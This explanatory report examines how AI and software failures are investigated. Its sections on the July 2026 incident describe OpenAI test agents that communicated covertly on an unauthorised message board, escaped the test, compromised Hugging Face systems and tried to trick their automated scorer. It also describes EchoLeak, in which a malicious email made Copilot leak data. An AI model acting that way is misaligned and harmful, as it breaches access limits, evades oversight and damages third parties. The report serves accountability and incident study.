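The framework also specifies the evidence investigators need for each category. All three require activity logs. System factors also require design documents and change logs, and contextual factors require records of each tool's version, permissions and errors. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for a set period, and to keep them longer if an incident needs investigation.

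They test the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that a malicious email could make it reveal confidential data. Nobody could tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures might need different fixes, and investigators would need to see the model's reasoning and the logs to tell them apart. Microsoft had not published either.

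None of the framework's three categories covers the organisation itself. A system prompt counts as a system factor, but the framework has no separate category for a manager who approved the prompt without testing it or an engineer who ignored an alarm. An investigator could use the framework to explain what the agent did, then use CAST to explain why people let the agent do it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

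The organisational questions were central in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
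| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to discover that its models were probably responsible |

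According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about the attack by the time OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The two companies made the connection when they compared records and saw that login credentials OpenAI had found matched some that Hugging Face knew were stolen.

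NTSB-style investigators would ask who received each warning, what they thought it meant and who had the authority to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. So far, the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Their investigation is the nearest AI counterpart to the work of an accident board, although the terms were very different:

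| | NTSB, Tempe | METR and Redwood, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | A legal right | OpenAI's permission |
| Scope | The Board decided | Seven agreed questions, with dates that OpenAI set |
| Decisions by managers | A main subject | Excluded |
| Control of the text | The Board's | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Time | 20 months to the final report | Six days on site, and a report within seven weeks of the attack |

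The seven questions covered the models and their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the effect of the test itself. The terms excluded the training that had produced the behaviour, the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Despite those limits, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that it checked how they had got each answer. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the investigators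 found that the agents could already produce them.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that its own staff had selected. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. To test how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A report based on the first visit alone would have been much less reliable.

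Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not replay the incident with one condition changed, as Anthropic did after the Claude incidents. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say that the copies they used made errors that took some time to catch, and that other errors probably remain.

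### The case for more independence

METR published a standard for such investigations shortly before it began work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers should lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The investigators should establish what happened and whether the agents would have done anything worse, find what in training caused the behaviour, and judge whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing a narrower report first.

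By that standard, the OpenAI investigation was a first report. Critics argue that it was far too narrow to count as independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, controlled access and could redact the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI can decide whether to invite it again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

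Pressure for more disclosure began in July, when executives at other AI companies demanded details and OpenAI promised in Fortune (2026) to publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the finished report omits the specific prompt researchers gave the agents, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's own account.

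OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. It says its customers' products have safeguards that the test lacked, and that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI chose to leave those safeguards out so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

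"Outlier" is also a generous description, because although the scale of the attack was new, the factors behind it were not rare. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common during training. METR's survey of several companies, published in May 2026, had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

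OpenAI accepts some organisational responsibility. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says "should have". The summary names poor escalation of warnings as a contributing cause. New rules specify who can stop a test, and for the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are sensible remedies for the failures OpenAI describes, but an outside investigator would still need to ask the staff who saw the warnings whether unclear rules or pressure to keep the tests running stopped them from acting.

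### Proposals for an AI incident board

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Some critics of the OpenAI investigation now want a law requiring companies to submit to an independent inquiry after any sufficiently severe incident. METR's proposal needs no new law, but it depends on companies agreeing to it.

The US government has already tried a board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts but could not issue subpoenas. In 2024 it reported on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service and called the company's security culture inadequate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major attack. An AI board would therefore need legal protection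 from the government as well as from the companies it investigates.

An AI incident board would also need rules about confidential information. An aviation board can publish a photograph of a broken part, but an AI developer may object to publishing its training methods, and details of an attack could help someone repeat it. The board could examine everything and publish only what is needed to support its findings, as long as the board itself decided what to leave out. A duty to preserve logs and old versions of models, like the one Ezell and colleagues recommend, matters at least as much as the power to demand them, because the board can't examine records that no longer exist.

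Deciding which incidents to investigate may be harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. A board limited to products on the market could miss a similar attack, and one limited to spectacular failures would never examine the insurer, whose extra denials arrived as 600 separate letters. Insurance and health regulators may be better placed to investigate cases like the insurer's, with a central board providing specialists and access to the developer.

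## Testing a developer's claim that the failure was impossible

Until there is an AI incident board with legal powers, investigators will often depend on what developers choose to tell them, and developers sometimes say that the failure could not have happened.

Suppose the knee patient's lawyer finds the surgeon's reasons on the new discharge form, although the denial letter says the file contained none. The lawyer suggests that the model overlooked them, and the developer replies that its model cannot overlook text in a file it has received. That may be true, but nobody can check the claim as stated.

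### From "cannot" to a checkable claim

To check the developer's claim, the investigator has to specify the event, version, conditions and frequency it covers. The claim might then read, "With the summer's weights, prompt and settings, the model never writes that a file lacks the surgeon's reasons when the file contains them." A reviewer can test this by comparing any letter with its file. One confirmed exception would refute the claim, but no number of correct letters would prove that the error never happens. If the developer instead claims that it happens less than once in 10,000 files, tests can support the claim as well as refute it.

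The wording also has to cover the right system. The developer could be right about the model, but that wouldn't help the patient if the insurer's document reader dropped the page before the model received it. "It cannot happen" is a different claim from "it did not happen here" or "something else caused it". When xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on an "unauthorized modification", for instance, it was describing a past event, so the relevant evidence was access logs, not the system's design.

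The investigator then asks what the claim rests on:

| Basis | Question to ask | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | What exactly did you prove, and about which version? | The proof covers a simplified description of the system |
| Tests | How many, on what inputs, and would they have revealed this failure? | Too few trials, or the wrong kind |
| A calculated probability | Which causes did you leave out? | The number covers only causes that were easy to quantify |
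| An absence of reports | How would a report have reached you? | Nobody was looking, or users had no way to report |

A proof is the strongest basis for claiming that a failure was impossible, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) identifies two weaknesses. The proof may contain a mistake, which better tools can make less likely. The formal description it relies on may also not match the real product and its surroundings, and better tools do not remove that problem. The insurer's engineers could prove that the payment software rejects any amount above a fixed limit. Proving that a language model reads every file correctly is much harder, partly because nobody has a formal definition of reading correctly.

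A developer may have no basis for saying the failure was impossible except confidence in its engineers. That is a reason to test the claim, but not to assume that the developer is lying. Anthropic withdrew its first judgement of the 2026 Claude incidents within six weeks, after replaying them.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that this could not happen. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct the exchanges from lawsuits and regulators' files:

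| Date | What AECL told hospitals | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | The machine could not deliver an electron beam without spreading it | Its engineers' view of the design |
| September 1985 | Changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer | A calculation about a switch |
| February 1986 | Neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused a patient's burns | Two pages of technical reasons, and no similar cases |
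| March 1986 | The machine could not have overdosed a patient, and AECL knew of no other overdoses | A day of tests that did not reproduce the fault |

The calculations dated from March 1983, when AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of faults that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and recorded no justification for the figure. It also left programming errors out of the analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them. The tree therefore covered only failures of the computer's hardware, although the machine relied mainly on software for safety.

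An omitted cause can make such a number meaningless. If a programming error had even a one in 100,000 chance of selecting the wrong energy, the true probability would be about a million times the figure in the tree.

AECL gave the second figure after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. It could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a small switch that reported the position of a turntable. The turntable moved different equipment into the beam for electron and X-ray treatment. AECL redesigned the switch's signals and claimed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", but it also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

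Even a correct figure for the switch would have established little about the safety of the whole machine. If the switch had accounted for 10% of the risk of an overdose, eliminating its share would have reduced the risk by only 10%. The claim still did harm, because the promised improvement was partly why hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, did not believe that the machine was responsible when a patient developed strange burns that December.

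AECL's statements about other cases were also unreliable. A patient in Georgia had sued the company in November 1985, and AECL had itself investigated the Hamilton accident. It had no reliable procedure for following up reports of injuries, and the law did not then require hospitals to report them. According to a government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. If each of ten accidents had a 1% chance of being reported, there would be about a 90% chance that none would be reported.

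### How a hospital physicist reproduced the fault

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, but he had received a massive overdose and died from it five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm checked and found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service.

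Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the entry quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

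The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but a programming error meant that the software checked for edits during only the first part of that time. A later edit could move the turntable to the electron position while leaving the much stronger X-ray beam selected. AECL's engineer still could not reproduce the fault the next day, until Hager explained that the data had to be entered quickly. The company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

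AECL's unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the failure were therefore evidence only that it did not occur when someone typed slowly. When a developer says it "could not reproduce" a failure, an investigator should ask how closely the developer copied the original conditions, including the timing and the habits of the person involved.

Hager's reproduction refuted the claim that the failure was impossible, but it did not rule out other faults. In January 1987 a second patient at Yakima received an overdose because of a different error. The software skipped a safety check whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass.

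An older model, the Therac-20, also contained the software error found at Tyler. Its separate hardware circuits prevented overdoses and blew fuses instead, often when new students were using the machine. The Therac-20's good safety record was evidence about its hardware and software together, so it did not show that the software AECL reused in the Therac-25 was safe.

### The rule of three

Developers more often support their claims with tests, and the number of tests determines how much the results can show. If a system fails with probability p on each input, the chance of no failure in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses this formula, which also gives the chance of missing a rare behaviour in a replay.

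Suppose there were no failures. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, an investigator looks for the p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which also gives the upper limit on the failure rate after a replay with no harmful runs.

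| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A developer can truthfully report seeing no failures in 10,000 trials while 300 people a day experience the failure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use. Even if all 2,700 hours had been free of faults, the true failure rate could have been as high as one per 900 hours.

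The result is more useful to the insurer than to the knee patient. If the developer ran 10,000 files containing surgeons' reasons and the model overlooked none, the true rate of overlooked reasons is probably below 0.03%, or three claims a quarter. That is too low to explain 600 extra denials, but overlooked text could still explain the knee patient's single denial.

That reasoning depends on several conditions:

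- The trials must resemble real use. If all 10,000 files had the old discharge form, they would be almost no evidence about the new one.
- The version must be the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the count starts again after every change to the model or prompt.
- The trials must be independent, so repeated runs of one file do not count separately.
- Somebody must notice the failures. If graders catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

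### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

For the most dangerous systems, the necessary number of trials is out of reach. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure:

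| Copies under test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would not be enough for a good estimate. Fixing bugs along the way does not make the method work either, because the common bugs appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating what an observer should expect from a system that has not yet failed. If the observer had no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of running for a million more. A developer's good record helps less than one might hope. If its last ten products all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next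 one an 11/12, or 92%, chance of meeting its target.

AI systems that handle documents are easier to test than flight computers. Butler and Finelli noted that a system with few inputs can be tested much faster than it runs in service. The insurer's system receives only about 110 claims a day, so its developer could run three million test claims on many copies of the model, which would lower the limit to one in a million.

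But somebody would have to work out the right answer to each claim, which at five minutes a claim would take one reviewer about 125 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible in engineering generally, so the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the judgement of its results were reliable.

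They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which never claimed that testing stops being useful at some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software entirely. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes official guidance that methods of predicting reliability from the development process did not give results worth relying on. This objection also counts against a developer who claims a very small failure probability without the trials to support it.

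### The Post Office's Horizon system

A damaging recent claim of this kind concerned Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 2000 to record transactions at its branches. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches under contract, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

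The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. For years it also denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's records. The denial mattered because a shortfall was weaker evidence against the person at the counter if Fujitsu, which operated the system, could change the account.

In a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the two sides agreed a list of questions that turned these statements into something a court could test. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, sets them out. On remote access, they asked:

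- whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data at all
- whether they could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent
- whether the system controlled and logged such changes
- how often anyone had made them
- how far they could have affected the accounts

Documents or a demonstration can establish that staff could alter data, but only good logs can show how often they did. Former Fujitsu engineer Richard Roll gave evidence that staff had altered branch data remotely, and Fraser found that Fujitsu could do so without the subpostmaster knowing. He also found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, by the claimants' barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), summarises the outcome as a ruling for the subpostmasters.

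Computer Weekly quotes Fraser's description of "bare assertions and denials" that amounted to maintaining that the Earth is flat. In an earlier judgment, reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, he considered the case of a Mrs Stubbs, whose MP was promised a full investigation. As far as he could see, this consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not accept that this was an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

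Even a true claim of high reliability would not have justified the prosecutions. Suppose 12,000 branches each closed their accounts 12 times a year, and Horizon balanced them correctly 99.99% of the time. It would still have produced about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 14, half of the people under suspicion would have been innocent. Investigators need to know what fraction of shortfalls the software causes, which can be large even when the software rarely fails.

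### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law made the Post Office's position easier to defend. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common-law rule that courts presume a computer worked properly unless somebody produces evidence that it did not. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on computer evidence to show that the machine had been working properly, but Parliament repealed it. A peer argued in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the presumption has since, in effect, reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

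A defendant can rebut the presumption in theory, but the evidence of a fault is usually inside a system that somebody else controls. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked ministers in March 2026 how people can challenge an error without proper access to the system that made it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts service's own software that caused evidence to be lost or appear lost.

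Courts have practical reasons for some presumption of reliability. Computers produce much of the evidence in ordinary trials, and the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's warning that making prosecutors prove every device reliable could slow cases down. The Horizon convictions also depended on failures to disclose known problems, which a different presumption might not have prevented.

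Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish the presumption and admit disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India all had more restrictive rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. Hansard records that the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure and that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The Bill became law on 8 May without it.

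In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same reasoning applies to computer evidence, new rules could require more disclosure but could not abolish the presumption. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was still contesting an appeal over Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon.

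### Toyota's unintended acceleration

A denial can also be right, or at least survive a serious attempt to refute it. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Many drivers reported sudden acceleration that they thought neither fault explained. Suspicion fell on the electronic throttle, which software opens and closes in response to the pedal. Toyota denied that the electronics were responsible.

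NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers spent about ten months analysing the problem, including more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault likely to have caused the large throttle openings that drivers had complained about. They found that two faults in the pedal sensor could in theory combine to open the throttle without recording an error code, but they found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

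NASA stated that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that its failure to find a cause did not vindicate the system. But the US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, turned the unsuccessful search into a claim of impossibility when he announced that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

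The question came before an Oklahoma jury in October 2013. Jean Bookout had lost control of a 2005 Camry in 2007, in a crash that injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs for much longer than NASA had, testified that corrupted memory could stop one of the throttle computer's tasks, which could leave the throttle open and would also stop some of the safeguards. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory was protected against such errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

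Barr's evidence makes it hard to maintain that the electronics could never cause unintended acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that they caused Bookout's crash. In the tests that supported his theory, engineers stopped the task deliberately, so the tests showed what the fault would do but not how often it occurs. The fault would have left no trace in her car once the computer restarted, so nobody could confirm or exclude it, though a civil jury needed only to find it more likely than not.

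How many such crashes software caused, if any, is still disputed. NHTSA examined recorders from several dozen cars in reported cases of sudden acceleration and found that most drivers had not braked, which suggests that many pressed the wrong pedal. Barr argued that the recorder could be wrong about the pedals if the same task had stopped. That is possible, but a theory is hard to test if the fault it proposes would also corrupt all the evidence against it.

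In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, and admitted misleading the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals. Those were mechanical defects, so the admission does not settle whether Toyota was right about the electronics.

### Tesla and the Key Largo crash

A case that reached a verdict in 2025 includes a testable denial about an AI system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

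In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla said he was solely at fault and that "no car in 2019, and none today, would have prevented this crash". It pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking.

The car's records support the factual claim about the accelerator. The automatic braking system was not supposed to brake while the driver was pressing the pedal, so a failure of that system is a poor explanation.

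The statement about every car is much broader. To support it, Tesla would need to show how other cars' systems would have behaved on the same approach, including any that warn a driver who looks away. One car that would have alerted McGee in time could refute it. An investigator could simulate the approach with different warnings, but this could not show for certain how McGee would have reacted.

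The claim also does not address much of the case against Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the company let Autopilot operate on a kind of road it was not designed for and encouraged drivers to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, he might have kept his eyes on the road. That would make its design a contributing factor even if no braking system could have saved the victims at the last moment.

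Access to the evidence was also a problem in this case. The plaintiffs asked for the data that the car recorded around the crash, and Tesla said it could not find them. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and they turned out to have been on Tesla's servers too. Tesla called this a mistake and denied hiding anything. The plaintiffs' experts said the data showed that the system had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it. Tesla's claim that it had no such data could be tested and was false, although the verdict does not prove that Tesla's account of the cause is wrong.

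### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it more costly for a developer to claim without evidence that a failure was impossible. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

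Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
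- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A presumed defect does not establish that it caused the harm. The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. Under the preamble, a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is difficult.

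The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, but only with evidence. A developer that answers "our model cannot do that" would have to produce the tests or logs behind the statement. This is nearly the reverse of the English subpostmasters' position, although the Directive governs civil claims, not prosecutions.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. It is not enough to show that the company's own engineers had never seen the fault.

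Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. An attacker who exploits a security weakness is such a third party, so proof of tampering would not be a complete defence for a developer whose defective software let the attacker in. Applied to the Key Largo crash, the rule would make Tesla liable for all of the victims' compensation, instead of a third, if Autopilot was defective. Tesla would then have to recover what it could from McGee. The injured person's own fault, however, can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability.

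The knee patient would probably gain little from the Directive. The insurer's system went into service too early to be covered, and the Directive compensates death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a refusal to pay on its own. A patient whose knee never recovered because a similar denial delayed physiotherapy might have a claim, if a court accepted that the software caused the injury. Even then, the manufacturer would have to disclose only the evidence it still had, and a 30-day log from the summer would no longer exist.
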